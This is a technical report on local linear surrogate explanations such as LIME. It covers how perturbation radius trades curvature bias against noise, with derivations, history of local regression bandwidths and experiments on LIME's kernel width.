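# Local linear surrogate explanations of language model decisions and the bias caused by large perturbations

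## What a local linear surrogate is

A local linear surrogate is a linear formula that approximates a complicated model near one input. Researchers in explainable machine learning fit such formulas to explain single decisions, such as why a classifier labelled a film review negative. The model can be anything that takes an input and returns a number, usually the probability of a label. It may be a large language model that outsiders can query through a company's interface but cannot inspect.

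The method needs only those replies. The user takes the input whose decision needs explaining (the explained point), changes it slightly in several ways, sends each changed copy to the model, and fits a linear function to the outputs. The coefficients of that function serve as the explanation. The best-known version is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), *Why Should I Trust You?*. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, applied the idea to the reasons a language model states for its own answers. It is not obvious how large the changes should be, and much of the trouble with these explanations comes from that choice.

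### The fitting procedure

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of methods that share the same basic steps. They generate inputs near the point being explained, collect the model's output for each, optionally give nearer inputs more weight, and fit a simple model to the results. The methods differ mainly in how they generate and weight the inputs. Before generating any inputs, the user has to choose the features, which are the quantities that will vary and appear in the explanation.

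In a toy example with invented numbers, a language model reads a short note about a patient and returns the probability that the patient needs urgent care. The note gives a temperature of 38.0 °C and a pulse of 100 beats per minute, and the model returns 0.60. The user picks temperature and pulse as features and moves each up and down once, temperature by 0.5 °C and pulse by 10 beats per minute. These step sizes are the radius $r$, the largest change the user makes to a feature. The change in temperature, in units of 0.5 °C, is $u_1$, and the change in pulse, in units of 10 beats per minute, is $u_2$.

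| Temperature | Pulse | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 38.5 | 100 | +1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 37.5 | 100 | −1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 38.0 | 110 | 0 | +1 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 38.0 | 90 | 0 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The last column comes from a least-squares fit. Least squares picks the constant $a$ and the coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

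$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - a - b_1 u_{i1} - b_2 u_{i2}\right)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the model's output on query $i$ and $n$ is the number of queries, five in this case. Because each feature goes up once and down once while the other stays put, the solution needs no computer. The constant is the mean of the five outputs, 0.60. The temperature coefficient is half the difference between 0.71 and 0.51, which is 0.10, and the pulse coefficient is half the difference between 0.65 and 0.53, which is 0.06. The surrogate is therefore

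$$\hat{y} = 0.60 + 0.10\,u_1 + 0.06\,u_2.$$

Real methods usually draw the perturbations at random and use many more of them. With $d$ features the formula has $d+1$ numbers to estimate, so $n$ must be at least that large, and in practice a good deal larger. The recipe itself has hardly changed. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, for instance, <br>

which appeared in 2026, sets out the same steps with Bayesian linear regression in place of least squares, so that each coefficient comes with a measure of its uncertainty.

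### What a coefficient means

The coefficient 0.10 means that if the temperature in this note were half a degree higher and everything else stayed the same, the model's output would rise by about ten percentage points. It describes the model's behavior, so it is not evidence that fever is dangerous. It is also not an estimate of the effect of a jump from 38 to 41 degrees.

Coefficients also depend on the units used. The pulse coefficient is 0.06 per ten beats, or 0.006 per beat, so the claim that temperature "matters more" than pulse holds only for the step sizes the user chose. Chen and colleagues add that the coefficients show which "dials" the model responds to but don't explain the mechanism behind the response.

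Someone with full access to a neural network could compute the slopes directly from its internals, without queries. Many people who need explanations don't have that access. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes proprietary black boxes from those too complicated for any human to follow, and a commercial language model is usually both. An auditor, a hospital or a customer can still send it inputs and record the outputs.

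### Why a straight line can work at all

The function from the chosen features to the model's output probability is the decision surface, $f$. With two features one can picture it as a landscape in which temperature runs east, pulse runs north and the height of the ground is the probability. A Taylor expansion describes the ground around the explained point $x_0$ after a small move $\delta$:

$$f(x_0+\delta) \approx f(x_0) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

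The first term is the level, 0.60 in the example. The second contains the gradient $g$, a list with one slope per feature. The third contains the Hessian $H$, a $d \times d$ table of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change as the features change. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each feature. The other entries give the interactions between features, such as whether an extra half degree adds more to the output when the pulse is high.

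A linear surrogate can match the model's level and gradient at the explained point, but it has no term for the Hessian. This omission matters little close to that point, because when the move shrinks to a tenth of its size, the gradient term shrinks to a tenth and the Hessian term to a hundredth. Suppose the triage model's output follows an S-shaped logistic curve in temperature, with a slope of 0.10 per half degree at the explained point. For a rise of half a degree, the gradient term adds 0.10 and the Hessian term subtracts only 0.004. For a rise of two degrees, the gradient term adds 0.40 and the Hessian term subtracts 0.067, a much larger share. *Multivariate Taylor Series* (Goel, 2025) states the general result that the error of the linear approximation vanishes faster than the distance moved.

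*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) notes that the fitted surrogate's coefficients also tend to the gradient when the perturbations come from a continuous distribution that closes in on the explained point. This requires the surface to be smooth there. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have surfaces made of flat steps, where every slope is zero, so a sufficiently local fit gives every feature a coefficient of zero. A language model that reported its confidence only in round figures, such as 0.80 or 0.85 with nothing in between, would cause the same difficulty.

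### Noise and the conflict over the radius

Noise prevents the user from making the perturbations tiny for the sake of closeness. A language model can return different probabilities for the same prompt, so Chen and colleagues treat each reported probability as the height of the surface plus a random error. The variance of that error is called the noise variance, $\sigma^2$.

Suppose the triage model's outputs for the same input vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. With steps of half a degree, the outputs of the two temperature queries differ by about 0.20, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is tolerable. With steps of a twentieth of a degree, the true difference falls to 0.02 but the noise stays the same. If the noise is normally distributed, the fitted coefficient then has the wrong sign about one time in four.

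With steps of two degrees the noise hardly matters, but the curve flattens towards both ends. The outputs are about 0.89 at 40 degrees and 0.22 at 36, and spreading the difference over eight half-degree steps gives a slope of about 0.08 where the true slope at the explained point is 0.10. Repeating the queries will reduce the noise but will not repair this error, which is the curvature bias. (In a matched pair of queries, one up and one down, the Hessian term cancels out of the slope, and the error here comes from higher-order terms of the expansion. Random perturbations do not pair off so neatly, and then the Hessian term distorts the slopes as well.)

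A good radius therefore lies between the two extremes and depends on the curvature, the noise, the number of queries and the number of features. The user knows the last two in advance and has to estimate the others.

A wide radius can give a coefficient the wrong sign as well as make it too small. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on a standard toy data set of two interlocking crescents, with two features, and fitted surrogates to 2,000 points from circles of four sizes around the same explained point. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones, where the surrogates also reproduced the network's decisions better. The coefficients and accuracy differed little between the two smallest circles. The experiment did not include random variation in the network's answers, so it covers only the harm from a radius that is too wide.

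They also argue that, apart from any noise, a tiny neighbourhood is a poor choice because an explanation valid almost nowhere is of little use. One could defend the slope of 0.08 as a fair summary of the model's behaviour between 36 and 40 degrees, and it is an error only if the goal was to find the slope at 38. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) makes the general point that the choice of neighbourhood determines what the explanation means.

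### Measuring the fit

The usual score for a surrogate is R-squared, the share of the variance of the model's outputs in the sample that the surrogate accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean output. In the triage example the surrogate misses four of the five outputs by 0.01, so the numerator is 0.0004. The denominator is 0.0276, and R-squared comes to 0.986.

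A value of 1 means a perfect match. Gaudel and colleagues explain that at 0 the surrogate does no better than the best constant, which ignores the features. Below 0, it does worse. A least-squares fit with a constant term cannot score below 0 on the queries it was fitted to, but it can on new ones. If nearer queries count for more, both sums use the same weights. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) give this weighted version in *Context-Adaptive Inference* and ask researchers to report the neighbourhood with the score, since the methods are most reliable where the model is nearly linear.

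### Fidelity and faithfulness

R-squared measures a surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the model's outputs in a stated neighbourhood. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determines the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

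A surrogate can have high fidelity but low faithfulness. Suppose the triage model ignores the pulse, and an auditor tests it with the notes of real patients, whose pulse rises by ten beats with every half degree of fever. A surrogate that uses only the pulse, with a coefficient of 0.10 per ten beats, then fits these notes exactly as well as one that uses only the temperature. Any split of the 0.10 between the two features fits equally well, so the auditor cannot tell from these notes which feature the model uses. A single note with the pulse raised by ten beats and the temperature unchanged would be enough to tell, because the pulse surrogate would predict 0.70 while the model would still return 0.60.

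Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind, though the surrogate approximated a whole model rather than one neighbourhood. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not. She argues only that the surrogate could not establish that COMPAS uses race, and does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores it.

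Varying each feature separately distinguishes the effect of pulse from that of temperature, but it can produce strange inputs, such as a patient with a high fever and a slow pulse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires the scores in an explanation to predict the effects of changing the input, using only the kinds of changes that occurred in the model's training.

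Even a surrogate that passed both tests would describe only the model's inputs and outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers who treat fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can be false, because different computations can produce identical outputs. Researchers also cannot check an explanation directly against the model's reasoning. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they use indirect tests instead, and that the results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose grading faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, if necessary separately for each neighbourhood of similar inputs.

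## How statisticians set the width of a local fit, 1970s to 1990s

Statisticians had to choose a radius long before anyone wanted to explain a classifier. To estimate a curve from noisy measurements when one straight line could not fit all of it, they fitted a separate line to the measurements around each point of interest and used the line's height at that point as the estimate. Statisticians call this method local regression and the width of the neighbourhood the bandwidth.

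Loader, in *Local Regression and Likelihood*, traces local polynomials back to 1866 and gives a life insurance example using mortality rates that Spencer published in 1904. A single least-squares line fitted to the rates runs above nearly all of them between ages 25 and 40, so an insurer who used it to set premiums would overcharge customers of those ages. Spencer's rule for averaging over 15 consecutive ages removes most of that error but leaves small wiggles, which probably come from chance. His rule for 21 ages removes most of the wiggles.

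The modern theory began with *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1977), which showed when weighted averages of nearby observations converge on the truth as data accumulate. Stone's local line weighted every point inside the window equally. Cleveland gave nearer points more weight in 1979, and *Locally Weighted Regression* (Cleveland and Devlin, 1988) extended his method, now known as loess, to several predictors. *Variable Bandwidth and Local Linear Regression Smoothers* (Fan and Gijbels, 1992) derived how the error depends on the bandwidth for one predictor, and *Multivariate Locally Weighted Least Squares Regression* (Ruppert and Wand, 1994) did the same for many. Fan and Gijbels published a textbook in 1996.

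Most of this work was about estimating the height of a curve. In Fan and Gijbels's method, the user fits a constant and a slope around each point, keeps the constant as the estimate, and discards the slope. Someone who reads a local linear surrogate uses the slopes instead. Curvature affects estimates of height and slope differently, so a bandwidth rule designed for one may be wrong for the other.

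### Symmetric perturbations

The calculations from here to the end of the subsection on fixed data are original to this report, except where a source is named. They use only the averages of powers of a uniform random number.

Suppose the user changes each of the $d$ features by an amount $u_j$, drawn independently and uniformly from $[-r, r]$, and gives every query equal weight. The average of $u_j$ is zero, and so is the average of any odd power. The average of $u_j^2$ is $r^2/3$ and the average of $u_j^4$ is $r^4/5$. With many queries, the constant $a$ of the least-squares fit is the average output, and the coefficient of feature $j$ is

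$$b_j = \frac{E[u_j\, f(x_0+u)]}{E[u_j^2]}.$$

Take first a decision surface that is exactly quadratic, so that the Taylor expansion with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$ has no further terms. In the average output the gradient term vanishes, and so do the interactions, because $u_j$ and $u_k$ are independent. Only the diagonal of the Hessian is left:

$$a = f(x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j H_{jj}\,\frac{r^2}{3} = f(x_0) + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)\,r^2}{6},$$

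where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The fitted level is therefore wrong by an amount that grows with the square of the radius, in line with Fan and Gijbels's result for one predictor.

In the numerator of each slope, every Hessian term is multiplied by one more $u_j$, so it becomes a product of three changes, which averages to zero. Therefore $b_j = g_j$ at any radius. A bowl, for example, rises equally on both sides of its lowest point, so it raises a fitted line without tilting it.

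A surrogate can fit badly and still have the correct coefficient at the explained point. Suppose the surface is $x^2$ and the explained point is $x = 0$. The fitted slope is zero, which is correct at that point, but the surrogate's R-squared is also zero because it accounts for none of the variation in the outputs. The slope still describes the neighbourhood poorly, since moving in either direction raises the output.

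The argument requires little beyond symmetry, meaning that each change is as likely as its mirror image and gets the same weight. It still holds if the user perturbs features together or gives nearer queries more weight.

A single random sample, though, is never perfectly symmetric, so the Hessian tilts the line somewhat. With one feature and a large sample, the tilt has a standard deviation of about $0.32\,|f''|\,r/\sqrt{n}$. It averages zero across samples, so it adds scatter rather than bias, but any one surrogate still has the tilt from its own sample, and repeating the same queries will not remove it. Matched pairs of queries, as in the triage example, remove it completely without requiring more queries.

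### Where the slope error comes from

Real surfaces are not exactly quadratic. The next term in the expansion contains the third derivative, which measures how quickly the curvature itself changes. In one dimension that term is $f'''u^3/6$, and it shifts the slope by

$$\frac{f'''}{6}\cdot\frac{r^4/5}{r^2/3} = \frac{f'''\,r^2}{10}.$$

A surface distorts the fitted slope when it bends upwards on one side of the explained point and downwards on the other, as an S-shaped curve does at its middle. Doubling the radius roughly quadruples the distortion.

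With several features, the slope of feature $j$ also picks up changes in the curvature along the other features:

$$b_j - g_j \approx \frac{r^2}{10}\,f_{jjj} + \frac{r^2}{6}\sum_{k \neq j} f_{jkk}.$$

The subscripts show which features the derivative is taken with respect to. Pulse can therefore distort the temperature coefficient if the surface curves differently along pulse in patients with a fever than in those without one. The $d-1$ terms in the sum may cancel or add up, and the formula alone isn't enough to tell which.

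A user who knows only the Hessian cannot work out the error in the slopes under symmetric sampling, because a large Hessian may come with a small third derivative, or the reverse. LAMP computes its radius from estimated curvature, but curvature is at best an indirect guide to what radius is safe for the coefficients.

### Perturbations in one direction only

Some features can move only one way. A patient with no previous admissions cannot have fewer, and an oxygen saturation of 100% cannot rise. Suppose the user draws $u$ uniformly from $[0, r]$ instead. Its mean is now $r/2$ and its variance $r^2/12$, and a quadratic surface with second derivative $H$ gives the slope

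$$b = g + \frac{H}{2}\cdot\frac{r^3/4 - r^3/6}{r^2/12} = g + \frac{Hr}{2}.$$

A line fitted to a parabola over an interval has the parabola's slope at the middle of that interval. The middle is the explained point when sampling is symmetric, but it is half a radius away when sampling is one-sided, so the coefficient is the slope for a slightly different patient. More generally, if the changes run from $-s$ to $r$, the error in the slope is $H(r-s)/2$.

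The slope error now grows with $r$ instead of $r^2$. To reduce the error by a factor of 100, the user has to reduce the radius by a factor of 100, whereas a factor of 10 would be enough with symmetric sampling.

The coefficient, which is what people actually read, is less accurate at an edge. Readers of the statistical papers could easily miss this, because the standard result about edges is reassuring but concerns only the level, which is the constant in the fit. Fan and Gijbels showed that a local linear fit estimates the level at the edge of the data with an error of the same order as in the interior. An average of nearby outputs, without a slope, is wrong by about $gr/2$ over $[0, r]$. Fan and Gijbels also found that the squared bias in the level is smaller at an edge and the variance larger, since fewer observations contribute. The uniform case agrees. With one-sided sampling, the error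 in the level is $-Hr^2/12$, half the size of the symmetric error, while the noise variance is four times as large for the same number of queries.

One repair is to fit a curve by adding squares and cross-products of the predictors, which Cleveland and Devlin recommended where a surface has peaks or troughs. With one-sided sampling, these terms account for the curvature (the Hessian) and remove the error of $Hr/2$. With symmetric sampling, they correct the level and reduce the scatter, but don't change the third-derivative error in the slopes. They also require many more queries, because a full quadratic surrogate for ten features has 66 coefficients to estimate, compared with 11 for a linear one.

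### The logistic curve

The logistic curve, $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, puts numbers on this. It is the S-shaped curve of the triage example, where one unit of $x$ corresponded to about 1.2 °C. At its midpoint the output is 0.5 and the true slope 0.25. The second derivative is zero there and the third is $-1/8$, so the fitted slope should fall below 0.25 by about $r^2/80$. The exact value for symmetric uniform sampling is

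$$b(r) = \frac{3}{2r^3}\int_0^r u \tanh\!\left(\frac{u}{2}\right)du.$$

The table compares the midpoint with a point at $x = 3$, where the model is already fairly sure of its answer.

| Radius | Fitted slope at the midpoint | Fitted slope at $x=3$ | Fitted level at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.250 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.048 | 0.946 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.058 | 0.923 |
| 4 | 0.153 | 0.081 | 0.836 |

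A wide window makes the fitted slope at the midpoint too small, as in the triage example. The slope is 5% too small at a radius of 1 and 39% too small at a radius of 4, where the queries cover outputs from 0.02 to 0.98. The approximation $r^2/80$ is nearly exact at a radius of 1, but at a radius of 4 it gives a slope of 0.05 when the fitted slope is 0.153. Because the approximation uses derivatives at one point, it is least reliable at wide radii, where the user most needs a warning.

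At $x = 3$ the error goes the other way. The curve is nearly flat there but steep at smaller $x$, and a window of radius 4 reaches the steep part, so the fitted slope is almost twice the true one. A reader comparing the two explanations would conclude that the feature matters about twice as much for the undecided case as for the confident one, but the true ratio is more than five. A wide radius makes decisions look more alike than they are, and there is no general rule for predicting whether it will exaggerate or shrink a coefficient.

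At $x = 3$, changing the input in only one direction distorts the estimated slope more than a moderately wide symmetric window does. With a radius of only 1, upward changes give a slope of 0.029 and downward changes give 0.071, while symmetric changes give 0.048, close to the true slope of 0.045.

### The best radius for a slope

So far the argument favours a tiny radius, and noise is the reason not to use one. If each output carries an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the user draws $n$ fresh queries uniformly from $[-r, r]$, the variance of a fitted slope is approximately

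$$\operatorname{Var}(b) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,r^2/3} = \frac{3\sigma^2}{n r^2}.$$

Halving the radius quadruples the variance of each estimated slope. That variance does not depend on the number of features $d$, as long as $n$ is much larger than $d$. The variance of the fitted level is about $\sigma^2/n$ and does not depend on the radius. A minimum radius is needed only to estimate the slopes. Someone who wanted just the level would do best with a radius of zero, sending the original input $n$ times and averaging the answers.

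In one dimension, the expected squared error of the slope is the squared bias plus the variance (the scatter from lopsided samples is left out, since pairing removes it):

$$\frac{(f''')^2 r^4}{100} + \frac{3\sigma^2}{n r^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best radius:

$$r^6 = \frac{150\,\sigma^2}{n\,(f''')^2}.$$

The best radius at the midpoint of the logistic curve, with 100 queries and a noise standard deviation of 0.02, is 0.58, or about 0.7 °C in the triage example. The bias is then about 0.004 and the noise in the slope about 0.006. A radius of 0.1 would raise the noise to 0.035, a seventh of the slope, while a radius of 2 would lower it to below 0.002 but raise the bias to 0.039.

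Because of the sixth power, the best radius is insensitive to most of its inputs. Underestimating the noise variance by half makes the radius only 11% too small. Halving the best radius takes 64 times as many queries, so adding queries is a slow way to make an explanation more local. The third derivative matters more. Estimating it at half its true value makes the radius 26% too wide, and it is hard to estimate from noisy outputs.

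Under this formula, doubling the best radius multiplies the expected squared error by 5.5, and halving it multiplies the error by 2.7. A user who is unsure should therefore probably choose a smaller radius, since more queries can make up for one that is too small.

The rule fails where the third derivative is zero, because the formula then gives an infinite radius. On the logistic curve this happens when the output is about 0.21 or 0.79. Fan and Gijbels warned of the same fault in rules for estimating the curve's value. If the second derivative is close to zero at the point of interest, a bandwidth computed from that point alone becomes very large, and the estimate is inaccurate because the curve bends elsewhere in the window. Any radius rule that divides by a derivative at a single point therefore needs an upper limit.

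### When the data are fixed

Statisticians in the 1970s to 1990s could rarely collect more observations, so narrowing the window left fewer points for each local fit and increased the variance of the estimate.

If $n$ observations are spread evenly over $d$ features, a window of radius $r$ contains a number of them proportional to $n r^d$, and the variance of the fitted level is proportional to $1/(n r^d)$. Halving the radius discards half the data in the window when there is one feature, and all but 1/1,024 of it when there are ten. For example, if 10,000 records are spread evenly from −1 to 1 in each of ten features, only about ten lie within 0.5 of the centre in every feature, fewer than the 11 a linear fit needs. The variance of the slopes is proportional to $1/(n r^{d+2})$, which grows even faster as the window shrinks because the remaining points also lie closer together.

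With one feature and a fixed pool, a best radius exists even for the level. If the pool has $m$ observations per unit of the feature, then

$$r^5 = \frac{9\sigma^2}{2m\,(f'')^2}.$$

This formula differs from the one for a slope estimated with fresh queries. It uses the second derivative rather than the third, and a fifth root rather than a sixth. Using it for a surrogate would balance the wrong bias against the wrong variance. It is right for an auditor who wants to estimate the level from a log of a model's past decisions, without new queries. To estimate the slope from the same log, the auditor would need a third formula, with a seventh root.

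Cleveland and Devlin measured the window by the fraction of the data it contained, so it widened automatically where data were thin. In one example, they fitted a surface to measured velocities across a spiral galaxy, NGC 7531. Local linear fits followed the peaks and troughs only when each used about a tenth of the data, and the surface was then very noisy. A local quadratic fit on four tenths of the data followed the pattern well. Its values ran from 1,440 to 1,757 kilometres per second, against 1,409 to 1,785 in the raw measurements, which include noise. In another example, on ozone pollution in New York, plots of the errors revealed a distortion in a linear fit that used 40% of the data. Instead of narrowing the window further, they switched to a quadratic fit on 80%, which removed the distortion.

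To help choose the fraction, they drew a graph they called the M plot, which shows the estimated total squared error for a series of window sizes and how much of it comes from bias and variance. They advised against simply taking the minimum, because the curve is often so flat near the bottom that chance could put the minimum at any of several widths with quite different mixtures of bias and variance. In data on the wear of 29 rubber specimens, the estimated error hardly changed between 30% and 50%, so they chose 50% to keep the variance low in a small sample. For exploring data, they would accept more noise, because a viewer can look past some noise but cannot see an effect that smoothing has removed. An explanation is arguably closer to exploration, which would favour a narrower window. However, the M plot measures error in the fitted level over the whole data set, so it cannot be used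 alone to choose the best radius for a coefficient at one point.

Fan and Gijbels let the bandwidth vary across the data and derived a formula for the bandwidth at each point that minimises the average squared error. The formula depends on the noise variance, the density of the data and the second derivative of the curve, none of which the user knows. They proposed estimating all three from a first round of fits and plugging the estimates into the formula. They proved that, for very large samples, the resulting curve approaches the one the true values would give. Because the formula takes a fifth root, an error of a factor of 2 in the variance or density changes the bandwidth by a factor of only about 1.15. The second derivative is squared in the formula, so the same error there changes the bandwidth by a factor of about 1.3. They left open how quickly the plug-in method approaches the best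 achievable error, which they called the decisive question for practical use. Their large-sample proof therefore offers little reassurance for a fit based on a few dozen queries to a language model.

### The same trade-off in gradient estimation

Engineers who want to minimise a quantity they can only measure with noise often estimate its gradient from fresh queries, as a surrogate does. They perturb the inputs at random, estimate the gradient from the outputs, and then take a step downhill. *Hessian Inverse Approximation as Covariance for Random Perturbation in Black-Box Problems* (Zhu, 2020) analyses a standard version of this method. The user changes all the features at once in a random direction $\Delta$, scaled by a small number $c$, and then makes the opposite change. The difference between the two outputs, divided by $2c$, measures the slope in that direction. Multiplying this slope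 by a vector computed from $\Delta$ gives an estimate for every feature.

Zhu proves that when the errors in the two outputs are independent, the bias of this estimate is of order $c^2$ and comes from third derivatives, while its variance is of order $1/c^2$. The fitted slope above has the same orders, with $r$ in place of $c$. In both cases the second derivatives cancel because each query has a mirror image. In Zhu's analysis $c$ should shrink as $k^{-1/6}$, where $k$ is the number of steps taken, and the distance from the minimum then shrinks as $k^{-1/3}$. The surrogate's error in the slope shrinks at the matching rate, $n^{-1/3}$, when the best radius is used. Zhu's search moves to a new point after each step, so only the rates, not the constants, carry over to an explanation of one fixed input.

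The trade-off depends on the noise being independent. Zhu also considers measurements that share the same randomness, such as two runs of a simulation with the same random numbers. Most of the noise then cancels in the difference, so the variance no longer grows without bound as $c$ shrinks, and the error can fall at the faster rate of $k^{-1/2}$. A user who could fix the randomness in a language model's answers might likewise be able to use a much smaller radius. But Zhu's proof assumes that the output changes smoothly with the input when the randomness is fixed, and a model that writes its probability as rounded text would violate that assumption.

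Zhu's main proposal is to vary the step size across features instead of using a single radius. In Zhu's example, a quantity curves 100 times as sharply along one feature as along another. Equal steps would suit neither feature, so the sharply curved one gets steps about a tenth as large as the other's. The method estimates the Hessian as it runs and uses it to set the steps. In a test with 20 features and very unequal curvature, it came closer to the minimum than the standard method did with the same number of queries. The test only measured success at finding a minimum, and a radius that works well for that may not work well for estimating a slope.

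The problem of scale is the same in both settings, though. Cleveland and Devlin could put the predictors in comparable units before measuring distances by dividing each one by its standard deviation in the pool. A surrogate built from fresh queries has no such pool unless the user supplies one. If two features are considered separately and in the same units, the formula for the best radius implies that a feature with a third derivative eight times as large needs half the radius.

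## LIME and its fixed kernel width, 2016 to 2020

LIME applied local regression to explaining classifiers in 2016, but without the methods statisticians use to choose a bandwidth. For tabular data, it sets the kernel width from the number of features alone, without accounting for curvature or noise. Studies from 2018 and 2020 showed that its explanations can fit the whole data set better than the area around the explained point, and can leave out a feature the model relies on. Curvature causes some of these failures. The rest come from how LIME sorts feature values into bins, and they occur even when the decision surface is straight.

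### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues start by choosing features a person can understand, which need not be the ones the model uses. A text classifier may work on long lists of numbers, but the explanation has one feature per word, equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For a photograph, the features are patches of similar pixels, either visible or greyed out. The input being explained is therefore represented as a list of ones.

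LIME makes each sample by keeping a random selection of these features and switching the rest off. It turns the sample $z'$ back into an ordinary input $z$, queries the model, and gives the sample a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the explained point $x$:

$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the kernel width. (The original paper has no 2 in the formula, but the software does.) LIME then looks for the simple model $s$ that minimises

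$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - s(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(s).$$

The first term is the weighted squared error, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for up to $K$ features and to infinity for more. Searching every combination of $K$ features would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. It then refits the model on the chosen features by weighted least squares.

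To test LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten features per review. They therefore knew which features mattered, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words, but little evidence that its coefficients have the right size or sign. The test doesn't show how well a default kernel width works, because they tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation.

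"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input being explained. It suggests estimating how well the explanation fits the model on the perturbed samples and showing the user that estimate. The LIME library's documentation lists R-squared among the values that its fitting routine returns.

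### The default for tables

The 2016 paper dealt with text and images, and the library added a version for tabular data, such as patient records. By default, this version divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set. It makes a sample by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from within it. The features in the explanation are again zeros and ones, but a 1 now means the sample falls in the same bin as the explained point. LIME draws 5,000 samples, fits the surrogate by ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients), and shows at most ten features.

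Unless the user chooses otherwise, the kernel width for $d$ features is

$$\nu = 0.75\sqrt{d}.$$

The square root makes sense because two lists of $d$ zeros and ones can be at most $\sqrt{d}$ apart, so the width is three quarters of the largest possible distance. No derivation supports the 0.75, and Molnar asks in his textbook chapter *LIME* where it comes from. RapidMiner's *Local Interpretation (LIME)* instead uses $0.2\sqrt{d}$ and attributes the rule to LIME. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* sets the width to 25 for any number of features, which gives nearly every sample the same weight unless there are hundreds of features.

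The standard default is not very local either. If $k$ of a sample's $d$ features fall outside the explained point's bins, its weight is $\exp(-k/(1.125d))$. Even a sample that differs in every feature gets a weight of 0.41, and a typical one, which differs in three quarters of them, gets 0.51. With ten features, only about one random sample in a million matches the explained point's bins on all ten, so 5,000 samples will almost never include one.

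If a user switches the bins off, LIME draws each feature from a normal distribution and measures distances in standard deviations. The samples centre on the mean of the training data, not on the point being explained. Molnar considers this a problem, but notes that it makes the samples more likely to include different predictions, which LIME needs to produce an explanation. Ribeiro (2016) listed better ways to sample around a point in tabular data among ideas for the library.

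### The half-moons experiment

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested LIME on a random forest trained on the same kind of two-crescent data that Poyiadzi and colleagues later used. They explained three widely separated points and drew the line along which each surrogate's output equals 0.5. The forest's own boundary runs in different directions near the three points, but the three lines had similar slopes and followed the overall layout of the data. At one point the line sloped upwards where the nearest part of the boundary slopes downwards. (A surrogate with binned features cannot produce a slanted line, so the experiment appears to concern LIME with the bins switched off.)

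To measure this, they drew new points uniformly from a sphere around the explained point and checked how well the surrogate reproduced the forest's classifications. They called the result local fidelity. The surrogate stayed the same when they changed the sphere's radius. Fidelity was clearly worse in small spheres than in large ones, the opposite of what a local explanation should achieve.

A short calculation shows why the weights did not prevent this. Suppose each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the explained point has the value $x$. Samples from a normal distribution around 0, weighted by LIME's kernel around $x$, behave like samples from a narrower normal distribution centred on

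$$\frac{x}{1+\nu^2}.$$

If the surface is quadratic, the fitted coefficients are its slopes at that centre. With the default width, the centre lies 53% of the way from the explained point to the data mean for two features, and 85% of the way for ten. With ten features, a patient whose temperature is two standard deviations above the mean would get the slope that applies at 0.3 standard deviations, which is the same error that one-sided sampling causes. The forest's surface is not quadratic, so the percentages are only a guide, but they fit the finding that three different points received similar lines.

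Laugel and colleagues proposed moving the samples to the nearest decision boundary. Their method searches in growing spheres around the explained point until it finds an input that the model classifies differently. It then draws samples uniformly from a sphere around that input and fits the surrogate to the model's classifications there. They compared this method with default LIME and with LIME at a narrower kernel width optimised for each data set. The scores below are the average area under the curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

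| Data set | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower width | Samples at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
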